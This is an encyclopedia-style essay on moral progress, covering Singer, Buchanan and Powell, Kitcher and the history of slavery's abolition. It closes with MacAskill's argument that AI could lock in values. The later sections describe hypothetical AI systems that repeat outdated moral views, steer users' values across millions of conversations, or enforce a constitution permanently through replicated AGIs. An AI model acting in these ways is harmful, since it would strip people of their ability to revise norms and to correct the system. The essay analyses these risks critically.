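# Moral progress and whether AI systems should preserve humanity's capacity for moral change

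## What moral progress is: Singer, Buchanan and Powell, and Kitcher

Moral progress is change for the better in a society's moral beliefs, norms or practices. Philosophers who write about it usually start from cases that few people now dispute. Philip Kitcher, a philosopher of science who later turned to ethics, works from three: the abolition of slavery, the expansion of opportunities for women, and the acceptance of love between people of the same sex. Philosophers disagree about what makes these changes improvements and what caused them, and some think a society could lose the gains quite easily.

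Artificial intelligence has made moral progress a practical concern. *Alignment* is the work of making an AI system act in line with intended goals or values. A system's *training-time values* are the moral outlook it acquires during training from data, human ratings and written principles. Some writers fear that widely used systems could hold a society to that outlook for a very long time, a danger they call value lock-in. This fear raises the question of whether AI systems should preserve humanity's capacity for moral change and, if so, what that capacity is.

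### Change, progress and regress

*Moral change* is any shift in a society's moral beliefs, norms or practices. *Moral progress* is a change that improves them, and *moral regress* is a change that makes them worse, often by undoing an earlier gain.

Many improvements in human life are not moral progress in this sense. Allen Buchanan and Russell Powell, in *The Evolution of Moral Progress* (2018), set aside changes that happen by luck, through causes nobody controls. Such a change may be morally welcome, but it is moral progress in the strong sense only if people's moral capacities improve or people use them better. For example, the end of a famine does not qualify if it results from a run of good harvests, but it might if a society decides nobody should starve and fills its granaries accordingly. In a review of the book, Allan Gibbard similarly distinguishes the enormous fall in desperate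 poverty from an improvement in "prevailing morality and its hold on us."

A historian can record that a country stopped punishing blasphemy without judging the change, but she needs a standard to call it progress. Moral realists think that some moral claims are true whatever anyone believes, much as claims about the age of the Earth are. On their view, a society progresses as its beliefs and conduct come closer to the truth. Constructivists think that valid norms are the ones people would reach through an idealized procedure of practical reasoning, such as reasoning with full information and without bias, and that progress is movement toward those norms. Kitcher calls the realist picture the "Discovery View" and rejects it, and Hanno Sauer, in *Moral Teleology* (2023), argues that realism cannot account for moral progress. But neither camp has a complete list of correct norms to check history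 against, and this matters more for judging actual changes than the dispute between them does.

### Reasons that outgrow the group

Peter Singer begins *The Expanding Circle* (1981) by asking why animals that disadvantage themselves to help others are common, when natural selection should eliminate them. Kinship explains part of it. A person shares on average half her genes with a child or full sibling, a quarter with a niece and an eighth with a first cousin, so genes that make her take risks for relatives can spread. Reciprocity explains more. Suppose a rescuer runs a 5 percent risk of drowning to save a stranger who would otherwise face a 50 percent risk. If the stranger later returns the favor, each has swapped one 50 percent risk for two 5 percent risks. Reciprocity benefits only animals that can recognize cheats and refuse to help them, and only once there are enough such animals. Singer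 also allows a smaller and more disputed role for competition between groups, which favors generosity within the group and works best alongside hostility to outsiders. Evolution therefore leaves people with real concern for others but limits whom that concern covers.

Language and reasoning change what people can do with this inheritance. A dog can growl at one stranger and wag its tail at another without explaining itself. A person who takes her neighbor's nuts but forbids the neighbor to take hers has to give a reason that everyone in the tribe could accept, and "because it benefits me" will not satisfy them. She might say that she is a great warrior and that great warriors deserve more. This is self-serving, but it also commits her to accepting that any equally good warrior gets the same share and that she loses hers when her skill fades.

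That still falls well short of equal concern, since a tribe could agree on impartially worded rules that ignore people's interests. Singer argues for equal concern by ruling out the alternatives. Someone might defend a rule, such as always keeping promises, regardless of its effects on anyone. She may be voicing a preference, in which case the group should weigh it alongside everybody else's. Or she may be claiming that the rule is true independently of all preferences. Singer thinks nobody has explained what such a truth would be or how it could give people a reason to act. He draws on the Oxford philosopher J. L. Mackie, who thought that objective values would be utterly unlike anything else in the universe. Having rejected both defenses, Singer is left with the principle of giving equal weight to the interests of everyone affected.

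The last step extends the principle beyond the group. Within the group, "it benefits me" fails as a justification. "It benefits my society" has the same form, so a person who rejects one while accepting the other is inconsistent. Singer compares reasoning to an escalator because people who step on to travel a few meters find it hard to get off before the end. He thinks the end is reached when the principle covers every being that can feel pleasure or pain, including most animals. He excludes trees and mountains because imagining oneself in the place of a tree yields "a perfect blank."

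Some history supports his view. Many European countries once confiscated the property of foreigners who died there. France abolished the practice in 1790 in the name of human brotherhood, brought it back within a few years for citizens of countries that did not reciprocate, and dropped that exception in 1819. England did not give foreigners the same inheritance rights as British subjects until 1870.

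The elimination step is the weak one because it works only if there are no moral truths independent of preference. In the preface to the 2011 edition, Singer wrote that he had become more open to objective truth in ethics. If there are such truths, equal consideration of interests might be one of them, but the rules Singer wanted it to replace might be too.

A more common objection is that moral circles do not widen uniformly. Many modern societies ignore claims that gods and ancestors once had. Some animals have lost the protection that religion gave them, and it is far from clear that farm animals live better now that more people profess concern for them. Singer can answer part of this objection, since he describes reasoning as a pressure that other forces can overcome and expects generations to pass without any movement. But this leaves open what those forces are and when they overcome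 reasoning.

### Threat, security and norms that people can revise

Buchanan and Powell propose that the tendency to exclude outsiders from moral concern develops much as armor does in some species of water flea. These fleas grow spines and helmets only when they detect the chemical traces of predators in the water where they develop. Armor slows the animal down and uses energy, so selection has favored fleas that grow it conditionally. On their account, the tendency to exclude develops when people pick up signs that, in the human past, reliably accompanied attack, exploitation, disease or competition for resources from other groups. Exclusion has drawbacks too, since a group that shuns its neighbors forgoes trade, marriages and alliances. Buchanan and Powell call the mechanism a toggle but allow that a dial may fit better, because a morality can be more or less inclusive, and can include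 along one dimension while excluding along another.

The evidence is indirect, as it is for most of prehistory. Long-distance trade may be older than language, and hunter-gatherers commonly marry outside the group and form military alliances, which would be hard for creatures with a fixed hostility to strangers. Chimpanzees, whose food is scarce and scattered, raid and kill their neighbors, while bonobos, with plentiful food, live fairly peacefully beside theirs. Buchanan and Powell concede that early humans were probably more like chimpanzees than bonobos. But their case for the possibility of progress requires only that people can respond to strangers with either hostility or tolerance, depending on conditions. It does not require that natural selection produced a specific mechanism for switching between the two.

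Buchanan and Powell therefore call inclusive morality a "luxury good," meaning that it is likely to be widespread and stable only in highly favorable conditions, where people have overcome the insecurity, disease and conflict of the ancestral environment. If those threats return, the gains erode. The gains also erode if enough people merely believe that the threats have returned, which gives demagogues an opportunity. People tend to see threats because an ancestral human who wrongly trusted a stranger could die, while one who wrongly feared a stranger lost a chance to cooperate. Propagandists who describe a minority as rats or bacilli exploit that bias. A manual for schoolteachers in Nazi Germany instructed them to instill the Golden Rule in their pupils and to make clear that it applied only to racial comrades.

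Safety alone does not produce concern for outsiders, though, since groups at peace may deal with one another purely out of self-interest. To explain how people come to accept a norm that outsiders count, Buchanan and Powell rely on what they call *open-ended normativity*. In the wording that Gibbard quotes, this is the ability people have "in certain environments" to identify the norms they follow and the concepts they use, scrutinize them, modify them, and become effectively motivated to act on the modified versions. A person who sees that a norm is indefensible but keeps obeying it has not exercised the whole ability.

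Gibbard accepts that moral judgments have their own effects in history, but he doubts that the concept explains enough. The ability to revise norms does not determine how people will revise them, and some revisions are bad. It also leaves open why one thought convinces people while another has no effect, and in particular why anyone came to think that people owe something to animals or future generations, who contribute nothing to the cooperation that the rest benefit from.

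Other critics doubt that explicit reflection should be so central. In their review of the book, Brownstein and Kelly (2019) see no reason to count a change as moral progress only if such reasoning produced it. They also think Buchanan and Powell neglect family, friendship and community. They cite a study of about 1.55 million people in 166 countries, in which Diener and colleagues found strong social relationships "virtually necessary" for high happiness. If the markets and large institutions that accompanied wider moral concern have also weakened those relationships, a society may progress in one respect while regressing in another.

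Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu, philosophers who have defended moral enhancement by biomedical means, object to Buchanan and Powell's premise that human altruism is parochial at root. If it is, they argue, good conditions may switch off hostility, but it is hard to see where concern for distant strangers, for their own sake, would come from. On this objection, Buchanan and Powell have ruled out the inclusiveness they wanted to explain. A possible reply draws on a scenario in Buchanan and Powell's book, in which early humans, living in tiny family groups, helped anyone they met, and culture later narrowed the habit. However, Buchanan and Powell have no direct evidence for this scenario, and their own comparison with chimpanzees counts somewhat against it.

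### Why an account of progress has to be provisional

Buchanan and Powell decline to give a final definition of moral progress. They list kinds of it, such as better compliance with valid norms and better moral motivation, and treat the list as open to revision because humans are fallible. Earlier generations got important parts of morality wrong, and the causes of their errors, such as motivated reasoning and false beliefs that survive correction, still exist. It would therefore be rash to define progress as growing compliance with whatever norms people now think valid.

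The provisional stance is a claim about knowledge, so the argument for it holds even if moral facts are fixed. A realist who wants to measure progress against a fixed list of moral truths must also assume that human beings can now discern all of them, which past errors make very hard to believe. Constructivists are, if anything, in a worse position. If valid norms are those that an ideal procedure would yield, then people today, who reason in less than ideal conditions, have to guess both what those norms are and how far their own reasoning falls short.

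Buchanan and Powell argue against defining progress as movement toward an ideal society, using a dilemma from the political philosopher Gerald Gaus. An ideal close enough to the present for people to judge reliably will probably share the present's blind spots. If it is distant enough to escape them, nobody can tell whether it would be good to live in or whether decent means could reach it. A vaguer ideal avoids both problems but gives no guidance. Buchanan and Powell consider small steps safer, but admit that these can leave the deepest injustices untouched. To guard against that, they want marginalized people to have a voice that others take seriously, and society to tolerate bold experiments in living.

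Inequality makes the errors harder to see. Buchanan and Powell describe a letter, found by Tocqueville, from an aristocratic grandmother in pre-revolutionary France. She writes tenderly to her daughter, then mentions with approval that the leader of a tax protest by her neighbors had died on the wheel and that the authorities had hanged thirteen protesters. Discrimination can also produce evidence that seems to justify it. If a society bars women from serious education, its members will meet few learned women and conclude that the ban was right. People may need to make some progress before they can see what further progress would be.

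### Solving problems without a destination

According to Justice Everywhere's *A Conversation with Philip Kitcher about Moral Methodology and Moral Progress*, Kitcher also thinks that morality has no predefined goal, and that early humans invented it because their sympathy for one another was limited. In lectures published in 2021 as *Moral Progress*, he treats morality as a "social technology." In his view, societies progress by amending their moral practices to overcome the problems they face. Medicine is a fair comparison, since a doctor can tell that one treatment is better than another without knowing what perfect health would be.

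When people complain about a problem and others shut them out of the discussion, Kitcher regards the exclusion as a correctable error. False consciousness is harder to correct, because the people affected may never complain. A society reserves certain ideals of the self, or pictures of what a person might become, for one group. Some people outside the group could benefit from pursuing those ideals, but at least some of them accept that such lives are not for them. In the extreme case, everyone in the society accepts the restriction, so nobody protests.

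Kitcher's remedy is a method of inquiry that he calls democratic contractualism. Kellogg (2022), in a review of Kitcher's *Moral Progress*, sets out its eleven principles. Inquiry starts when someone resents a situation that the accepted moral framework permits. If the complaint is urgent enough, it calls for an *ideal conversation*, which represents the perspectives of all stakeholders. Its participants consider only proposals consistent with the best available information and engage with one another's needs and feelings. A proposal is a justified resolution if the participants in such a conversation would endorse moving from the old situation to the new one. A change in moral practice is progressive if it would survive "an indefinitely proceeding sequence of justified resolutions." To address false consciousness, societies should also periodically ask, even when no one has complained, whether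 they can justify closing some ideals of the self to some groups.

Under Kitcher's test, people who call a change progress are claiming that later and better inquiries would keep it. Any such claim could still be overturned, which puts Kitcher close to Buchanan and Powell. Nobody can run an endless sequence of conversations, so in practice he accepts approximations. He told an interviewer at Justice Everywhere that France's Citizens' Convention on Climate was a good start, and that conversations about global warming must also represent future generations.

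*Pure proceduralism* is the view that a change counts as progress solely because the right procedure produced it. *Prospects for pure procedural moral progress* (2023) reads Kitcher this way and raises two difficulties. First, if only the procedure matters, nothing has gone wrong where nobody complains, so the periodic review has no justification. Kitcher could answer that confined people are missing lives that would be better for them, but this appeals to a standard outside the procedure and makes the procedure a tool for meeting it. Second, Kitcher grounds the method in its usefulness for living together, and one can accept that it is useful for this while still asking whether that is all that should matter morally.

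Both difficulties count against the strict reading. Someone who treated inclusive inquiry as the best available evidence of progress would avoid them, but would then have to say what progress itself is. Critics have also objected that oppressed groups have mostly won by taking power, and Kellogg doubts that conversation alone changes entrenched habits.

### Where the capacity for moral change lies

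For Singer, the capacity for moral change is reasoning. It belongs to people who have to justify themselves to others and who notice when they accept an argument at home but reject it abroad. A single stubborn person can exercise it, as Socrates did in Athens.

Buchanan and Powell would expect such reasoning to flourish mainly in good times. On their account, the capacity for moral change consists of revisable norms and conditions secure enough that people are able and willing to revise them. A society that became frightened, even without good reason, could lose this capacity while keeping all its philosophers.

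Kitcher holds that the capacity for moral progress depends on inclusive inquiry, so no individual can have it alone. Even a brilliant reasoner who works out what other people need without hearing from them has at best imitated the conversation they should have had.

A society could therefore keep one of these things and lose another. Its members might argue skillfully but hear from only half the people affected. Or they might live in safety, with a fair hearing for any complaint, but make none because they had stopped imagining other ways to live. Kitcher's periodic review is meant for this last case, and it is the part of his method he has most trouble justifying.

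## What the abolition of slavery shows about how morality changes

Enslaved people ran away, rebelled and founded free settlements in the backcountry, so slavery was never an example of Kitcher's hardest case, a wrong that nobody complains about. Medieval lawyers in the Latin tradition also thought slavery contrary to natural law, though they accepted it as a custom of nations. But the historian Christopher Leslie Brown told the careers organization 80,000 Hours that there were no movements to abolish slavery itself before the eighteenth century. Earlier critics had challenged only particular practices, such as the Spanish enslavement of Native Americans.

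Unfree labor was also very common. The writer Adam Hochschild put the share of people living in bondage at the end of the eighteenth century at well over three-quarters, counting serfs as well as slaves.

### From Quaker dissent to emancipation

The first sustained opposition came from Quakers, a Protestant group with no priests or fixed doctrine. By the 1680s some of them were arguing that slaveholding conflicted with their pacifism and their distrust of wealth, although other Quakers owned and traded slaves. Benjamin Lay, who had seen slavery in Barbados, was the most theatrical of the dissenters. At a Quaker meeting in New Jersey in 1738, he ran a sword through a hollowed-out book containing a bladder of red juice, spattering the people around him with what looked like blood. The Quakers disowned him, but by the 1770s they were expelling members who refused to give up their slaves.

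Anthony Benezet, a Quaker in Philadelphia, took the argument against slavery to outsiders by sending pamphlets across the colonies and to England. English Quakers, few of whom owned slaves, endorsed the American Quakers' position but at first refused to lobby Parliament for it.

In 1787 a small group in London founded a society to abolish the British slave trade, and Thomas Clarkson made the campaign his life's work. Wyman-McCarthy describes in *Antislavery in What We Owe the Future* how, within a few years, petitions flooded Parliament and a boycott of slave-grown sugar crossed social and religious lines. A conservative reaction to the French Revolution then stalled the campaign. It succeeded in 1807, after Prime Minister William Pitt's death led to a short-lived ministry that included several long-standing supporters of abolition.

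Slavery did not decline after the supply of captives stopped, though many campaigners had expected it to. Through the 1820s, slaveholders had enough allies in government to help write the rules meant to restrain them. Parliament passed the Slavery Abolition Act in 1833, which paid slave owners £20 million for the capital they had invested in enslaved people. This was about 40 percent of the Treasury's annual spending, and the government did not finish repaying the loan behind it until 2015. The enslaved people received nothing, and most had to keep working for their former owners, largely unpaid, until 1838. Brown attributes the payment to owners to the British elite's attachment to private property.

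### Whether slavery had stopped paying

The end of slavery needs little moral explanation if slavery was already failing as a business. The historian Eric Williams argued something close to this in *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944). He claimed that profits from slavery helped to finance the Industrial Revolution, and that British industrialists turned against the plantation economy once it was declining and no longer served their interests. Seymour Drescher replied in *Econocide* (1977) that the slave economy was thriving when Parliament abolished the slave trade, so abolition went against Britain's economic interests.

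William MacAskill, a Scottish philosopher and a founder of the effective altruism movement, collects figures that support Drescher's view in *What We Owe the Future* (2022). In the years before abolition, British colonies produced more sugar than the rest of the world combined. When slavery ended, the price of sugar in British shops rose by about half. Traders shipped more Africans across the Atlantic in the 1820s than in any other decade except the 1780s. From 1807 to 1867, Britain spent almost 2 percent of its national income each year on suppressing the trade, which it would have had little reason to do if the trade was dying anyway. Brown adds that he knows of no slaveholders in the Americas who gave up slavery because it was no longer profitable.

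This is strong evidence against the claim that slavery was in decline, but it does not rule out every economic explanation. According to Logos' *What We Owe the Past*, MacAskill dismisses Williams without engaging with him. In doing so, he draws on the historian Robin Blackburn, who considers his own findings consistent with a strong version of Williams's thesis. Slavery could have helped finance British industry even if industrialists did not later bring about abolition. Brown thinks historians have yet to settle how abolition and industrialization were connected. He also accepts that some of the abolition movement's support came from people who were rich enough to take part in politics but not to own slaves, and who resented slaveholders' wealth.

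### What the American Revolution changed

Brown's explanation starts from the gap between what people believe and what they do. He compares slavery to eating meat, which he says he cannot defend and does anyway. Many people in eighteenth-century Britain disliked slavery but tolerated it in roughly this way. European thinkers had also long had the idea of natural rights without extending it to enslaved Africans. This fits poorly with Singer's expectation that people who accept a principle at home will feel pressure to apply it abroad. That pressure may exist, but it had had very little effect in several hundred years.

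The dispute over the American colonies made it politically useful to argue about slavery. Colonists who objected to Parliament's taxes could not win by invoking British rights, because Parliament was sovereign under the British constitution. So they invoked natural rights, and Benezet and other Quakers asked why Africans did not have them too. British writers called the colonists hypocrites for holding slaves, and the colonists answered that British ships had brought the slaves.

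Neither side was proposing to free anyone, but by blaming each other for slavery, they treated it as a choice and no longer as simply how the world works. They also implied that opposing it was virtuous. Britain then lost the war, and for a few years some of its elite wondered what was wrong with the empire. Quakers, imperial reformers, and evangelicals who wanted to make piety fashionable all found that antislavery served their other purposes. Brown, in *Making Sense of Moral Change*, says this does not make them insincere, since people who act on a moral belief usually have other reasons too.

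Most British people also gave up very little by opposing slavery, because the slaves and nearly all their work were overseas. The loss of the American colonies had also weakened slavery's defenders. If Virginia and the Carolinas had still been in the empire, the planters' lobby would have been larger and Parliament would have been more reluctant to offend it.

### Whether abolition might not have happened

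MacAskill concludes that abolition was *contingent*, meaning it might not have happened. He thinks the world could have reached its present level of technology with slavery still legal and widespread, and in conversation with 80,000 Hours he tentatively suggested even odds of this. For comparison, he cites the Netherlands, arguably the first modern economy, where antislavery petitions attracted almost no signatures. He suggests that if the Industrial Revolution had begun there, a very different moral outlook might have spread with it.

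The historian David Eltis gives more weight to liberal ideas. In his view, once people in northwestern Europe believed in equal rights, consistency pushed them toward abolition. MacAskill answers that societies can live with inconsistency for a very long time. For instance, the United States conscripted almost two million men for the war in Vietnam, and its constitution still permits forced labor as a punishment for crime.

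Plant (2023), in *William MacAskill, What We Owe The Future*, finds it hard to believe that abolition would never have come. He points to movements for the rights of women, gay people and animals, in which many people seem to have had the same ideas at around the same time, and guesses that without a given pioneer, such a change would come decades later. But women's rights may not be an independent example, because Brown thinks the nineteenth-century women's movement came directly out of the campaign against slavery.

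The lack of independent examples is a problem for both sides. A persistent effort to ban slavery got going only once, which 80,000 Hours calls a big clue in its notes to the Brown interview. Thousands of years without such a movement suggest that one was hard to start. But the absence of other movements after 1807 is poor evidence of this, because Britain was using its navy and diplomats to press abolition on other countries. If abolition was bound to begin somewhere and then spread quickly, it would also have begun only once.

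Historians cannot avoid counterfactuals. As a contributor to Bunk notes, Max Weber pointed out that every claim about a historical cause implies a claim about what would have happened without it. But the implied claim can be modest. The same contributor holds that without the Civil War, slavery in the United States would not have ended in 1865, which leaves open whether it would have ended in 1890.

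Brown told 80,000 Hours that, given the world of the eighteenth century, the changes of the nineteenth were "very unlikely," but also that nobody can prove or disprove this. In his other interview, he imagines Clarkson dying of smallpox at age six. He thinks Britain might still have had an antislavery movement, though a different one, and says "there's no way to know" how things would have gone. He emphasizes the contingency of the movement's beginnings, and considers some kind of legislation far more likely once antislavery had become a permanent part of British politics. Michael Taylor, another historian of abolition, is less confident about that later stage and thinks emancipation could have taken decades longer.

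A single case can support Brown's narrower claim fairly well, because the records show how many separate things had to come together in the 1770s and 1780s. MacAskill's more striking possibility requires that no other route to abolition would have opened in the following two centuries, which the records cannot show.

### Campaigners, rebels and power

Schliesser (2022), in *On What We Owe the Future, Part 2 (some polemic)*, objects that MacAskill celebrates "moral entrepreneurs" such as Lay and gives too little attention to revolution, war and payments to buy off slave owners. MacAskill's book leaves out Lincoln and the main figures of the Haitian revolution. It mentions Olaudah Equiano and Ottobah Cugoano, formerly enslaved men who campaigned in Britain, only in passing.

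MacAskill focuses on Quakers because he wants to explain why people who benefited from slavery attacked it. Following Brown, he finds nothing mysterious in enslaved people resisting it. That is a good reason to study Quakers, but enslaved people's resistance may still be a large part of why slavery ended, even if it is easy to explain.

In 1791 enslaved people rose in the French colony of Saint-Domingue, the richest slave colony in the Americas. French officials there declared them free in 1793, and the revolutionary government in Paris extended emancipation to the other colonies the next year. Napoleon reversed the policy in 1802, but his army failed to hold Saint-Domingue, which became independent as Haiti in 1804. Britain had not yet abolished even its slave trade. Haiti is hard to reconcile with Brown's claim that no country abolished slavery independently of British example or force.

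Revolt also mattered in the British case, where a rebellion in Jamaica in 1831 and 1832 helped convince members of Parliament that slavery endangered the colonies. In the United States, as a contributor to the Claremont Review of Books argues, emancipation took a war and the help of people who had no sympathy for the enslaved.

Kitcher's reliance on inclusive conversation draws a similar complaint. Kellogg quotes one of the three commentators on his lectures (Amia Srinivasan, Susan Neiman and Rahel Jaeggi) as describing much moral progress as "a history of power." On this view, dominant groups use power against the oppressed until the oppressed seize some of it.

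Kitcher can agree that this is how things often went. According to Justice Everywhere, he thinks that past moral progress in general was needlessly slow and unsteady, and that his method would have made it faster and more thorough. This would be a good answer if slavery had lasted mainly because people misunderstood it. But Testini (2024), in a review of Kitcher's *Moral Progress*, points out that people often know what is right and lack the will to do it, and Brown thinks this was usually true of Britons who disliked slavery. The planters also had good reason to avoid a conversation they might lose.

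The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson, who has written about Britain's abolition of slavery, argues in *Moral Bias and Corrective Practices* (2015) and elsewhere that holding power over others biases moral judgment. Powerful people can ignore complaints from those below them, so they easily mistake what suits them for what is right. Because they share this bias, reasoning harder among themselves will not correct it, but challenges from the people they subordinate can. When subordinated people petition, refuse to work or rebel, they force the powerful to answer them, and they also provide evidence against convenient beliefs, such as the belief that slaves are content.

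Anderson's account explains more than the claim that progress is a history of power. The rebels of Saint-Domingue and the army Napoleon sent against them both used force, so looking only at power can't tell us which side stood for progress. Still, the powerful can draw the wrong lesson from a challenge. Brown thinks that the French and Haitian revolutions led the French to associate abolition with violence, and that this held back abolitionists in France.

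### Conditions for moral change

The Quakers' history suggests that moral change depends heavily on tolerating dissent. Because any member could speak from conscience, the majority could not easily dismiss critics of slavery as unorthodox. This freedom was not enough in Barbados, where the economy depended on slave-grown sugar and other Quakers soon silenced the critics. In Pennsylvania, slavery was common enough to trouble people, but not so central that questioning it threatened the social order.

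Testimony from the people harmed also helped, though perhaps more to spread the movement than to start it. Testini (2024), in *Progresso morale ed evoluzione*, discusses an account by Victor Kumar and Richmond Campbell in which reports from former slaves, preachers and activists opened the debate by exposing the horrors of slavery and undermining racist beliefs, but considers it simplified. The dates also count against it, at least in Britain, where Quakers had been objecting to slavery for about a century when Equiano published his life story in 1789. White campaigners also listened selectively. Brown says none of them really asked enslaved people what they wanted, which may help explain why the settlement compensated only the owners.

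The campaigners lost for most of fifty years. They could keep campaigning because they were free to publish, petition and form societies, so they were still active when politics turned in their favor for unrelated reasons. The Reform Act of 1832, for example, widened the franchise and brought in a Parliament much more open to abolition, although it was passed for other reasons. Parliament's power to undo what earlier Parliaments had protected also mattered. That kind of power carries a risk, since Napoleon was able to reverse France's 1794 law abolishing slavery.

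None of these conditions is strictly necessary. Enslaved people in Saint-Domingue had no vote and no lawful way to organize, but they ended slavery there by winning a war.

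## The argument that AI could halt moral change, and the replies

Eighteenth-century slaveholders could not make slavery permanent because they died, could not choose what their grandchildren would believe, and were protected by laws that depended on soldiers, judges and politicians who might change sides. MacAskill thinks advanced AI could remove all of these limits, allowing people who held power at the right moment to make their values permanent.

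### MacAskill's argument

In outline, the argument of *What We Owe the Future* runs:

1. The values that prevail in a society are contingent, so they could easily have been different.
2. Advanced AI could make one set of values last for an extremely long time.
3. The values that prevail today are probably flawed in ways that few people notice.
4. So people should avoid fixing present values and should keep their options open.

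Reason's *What We Owe the Future Is Liberalism* quotes MacAskill defining value lock-in as an event that makes a single value system, or a set of them, persist for an extremely long time. *Short summary of What We Owe The Future* gives his example of a loose precedent, Confucianism, which was fairly obscure before it rose under China's Han dynasty and then stayed influential for over a thousand years. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can learn as wide a range of tasks as people can and do them at least as well, might last much longer. It is software, so its owners could copy it exactly and move it to new machines whenever the old ones wore out.

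The argument depends less on its first premise, which rests largely on abolition, than it seems to. Even if abolition would otherwise have been certain by 1900, a lock-in in 1700 would have prevented it. Someone who thinks MacAskill exaggerates the role of chance can therefore accept his conclusion, provided that values improve slowly and lock-in could come early. Contingency matters more to his further claim that people alive now can influence which values last.

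The third premise has older support in John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859), which argues that every age has held opinions that later ages found false and absurd, so the present age should expect the same of its own. This holds even if the later judgment is sometimes the mistaken one. Most people were wrong about slavery either in 1700 or now, so a confident majority can be wrong. Mill thought people should still act on the best moral views they have, while protecting the freedom that lets them discover their mistakes. Recent work on AI and value change uses the same argument. *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment* concludes that AI systems should neither change people's values illegitimately nor prevent legitimate changes.

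MacAskill's ideal is a *long reflection*, in which humanity would reach a stable state, safe from catastrophe, and then debate what a flourishing society would be. *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (2022), by the economist Robin Hanson, quotes him as saying that this reflection could be worth many centuries and should come before irreversible steps such as locking in values or settling other star systems.

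### How the argument changed in 2025 and 2026

MacAskill has since reworked these ideas in *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), published by the research nonprofit Forethought. He finds "lock-in" an awkward term because it suggests a state nobody can leave, and he is at least as worried about rulers who could change their minds but never do. He asks instead whether an event could easily have gone otherwise, whether its effects would last for a good part of civilization's lifetime, and whether they would predictably make the future better or worse. He guesses, from personal judgment rather than data, that about a third of the variance in how good the future could be will disappear this century, mostly for reasons other than human extinction or an AI takeover.

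Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026) also gives the long reflection a smaller role, treating it as one version of *viatopia*, an intermediate state from which society is on track for a near-best future. Society can aim for such a state without knowing what that future is, just as a teenager with no career plan can still see that an education will help. MacAskill contrasts aiming for viatopia with solving the most urgent problems one at a time, which he thinks gives too little guidance when AI raises many huge problems at once. This objection also challenges Kitcher's problem-solving approach.

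His practical advice now includes explicitly temporary commitments. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025) recommends that major new laws and institutions lapse unless people renew them, perhaps after 20 years. Thomas Jefferson wanted every law to expire after 19 years. A modern precedent is Intelsat, the international project that built the first global satellite communications network. Its members started with interim agreements, began renegotiating after five years, and had definitive agreements in force four years later. Knowing that the first terms were temporary helped persuade countries other than the United States to join.

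### Models that keep their training-time values

AI could slow moral change even without a dictator. In the most ordinary case, people would consult models that repeat the moral outlook of the time when developers trained them.

Suppose a London company had built such an assistant in 1700, based on the majority opinion of literate English people, and that it had become widely used. A Quaker in Pennsylvania, uneasy that his neighbors keep slaves, asks it whether slavery is wrong. It would probably have answered that most nations had kept slaves, that the Bible regulated slavery without forbidding it, and that the law allowed it. It might have advised him to urge his neighbors to be merciful and to teach their slaves Christianity. If he persisted, it could have added that hardly anyone outside his small sect wanted to go further. All of this would have been an accurate summary of respectable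 opinion.

The assistant probably would not have stopped Benjamin Lay, who did not defer to consensus. The greater danger is its effect on the people he was trying to persuade. Quakers argued about slavery for some ninety years before they began to expel slaveholders, and at any time in those years any of them could have asked the assistant whether critics like Lay had a point.

Kenward and Sinclair (2021), in *Machine morality, moral progress, and the looming environmental disaster*, make the general version of this argument. They say moral progress has come from minorities persuading majorities through reasoning, example and sacrifice. On their account, machines impede that progress if people sometimes follow a machine when they might otherwise have followed a human reformer. They expect companies to build machines that reflect prevailing norms, because people trust systems that agree with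 them. They also expect users to rely on such machines to avoid discomfort, for example by citing a machine's approval when their conduct falls short of their professed values.

A developer could try to build in better values than the majority's, but Kenward and Sinclair also object to this. They argue that an engineer's choice of progressive values has no democratic legitimacy and may backfire, because people tend to resent do-gooders and discount advice from outsiders, and would have both reasons to reject a machine that preaches. They base this prediction on research into how people treat one another, and knew of no study that tested it on machines giving moral advice. They also concede that AI might sometimes help moral progress, and do not estimate how large the risk is.

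Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at Google DeepMind, looks for a middle course between copying the majority and overruling it. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020), he argues that designers should look for principles that people with different moral beliefs could accept as fair, rather than try to find the one true morality and build it in. He considers human rights that many traditions endorse, rules that people would choose without knowing their own place in society, and methods such as voting that combine people's views. In 1700, these approaches could have given very different answers about slavery. A vote among English property owners would have kept it, while people who did not know whether they would be planters or slaves would have had good reason to reject it.

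Gabriel and Vafa Ghazavi, in *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (2021), place AI in a longer history of technologies that lock in values, and ask how it could reflect the different values that groups of people hold. *Ethical and Social Risks of Harm from Language Models* (2021), which Gabriel wrote with Laura Weidinger and others, warns that a model built from the language of one community at one time can entrench the norms and categories of that time unless developers keep updating it. In later work with Geoff Keeling, Gabriel argues that alignment should aim at whatever principles a fair process produces. This approach leaves more room for moral change than a fixed list of principles would, because the process can be repeated when circumstances change.

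Updating is only a partial remedy. If the company in London had retrained its assistant every year on current opinion, the assistant would have opposed slavery only once most people already did, and its advice would have delayed that shift. In *The Specification Trap*, Spizzirri (2026) adds that concepts can change their meaning while the data stay in the old vocabulary. For example, developers may train an assistant to seek users' consent, meaning explicit approval. Users who have grown attached to the assistant may then approve things they would once have refused. Spizzirri objects to specifications that stop responding to the world they govern, not to writing values down.

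### Models that steer their users

A model can also change what people value, whether or not its own values are out of date. In *The importance of AI character*, MacAskill and Davidson (2026) consider a voter who asks an AI whom to vote for. She has weak views and only a vague idea of how to think the question through, so she would accept many kinds of answer. The AI might recommend a candidate or help her work out what she cares about. Either response may have a small effect in one conversation but a very large effect across hundreds of millions of conversations.

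They think the market leaves developers a lot of freedom over how models behave, though they take seriously the objection that competition will decide this, since users who dislike a model's character can switch to another. A model that encourages users to reflect on their values might annoy them slightly, but not enough to make them leave. Developers' early choices may also shape what users later want. People who grow up with AI that has ethical commitments may be shocked when a model helps with something cruel, while people used to AI that acts purely as a tool may expect help with anything legal.

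This kind of influence does not by itself cause lock-in. Newspapers and churches have long influenced moral opinion, but they have disagreed with one another. The danger is greater if a few similar models advise nearly everyone, because people who change their minds will then tend to do so in the same direction.

### Rulers and AI systems that enforce values

MacAskill most fears the third possibility, which requires force or the power to design minds. In the 2025 Forethought essay, he summarizes an analysis by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman of how a dominant state could make a constitution permanent. The state would train an AGI to understand the constitution and aim to enforce it. It would put the AGI in charge of police and military systems, or build those systems to obey the constitution. It would store copies of the AGI in many places, and reload the original from time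 to time to check that its successors had not drifted. MacAskill compares this to summoning the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to interpret the American constitution.

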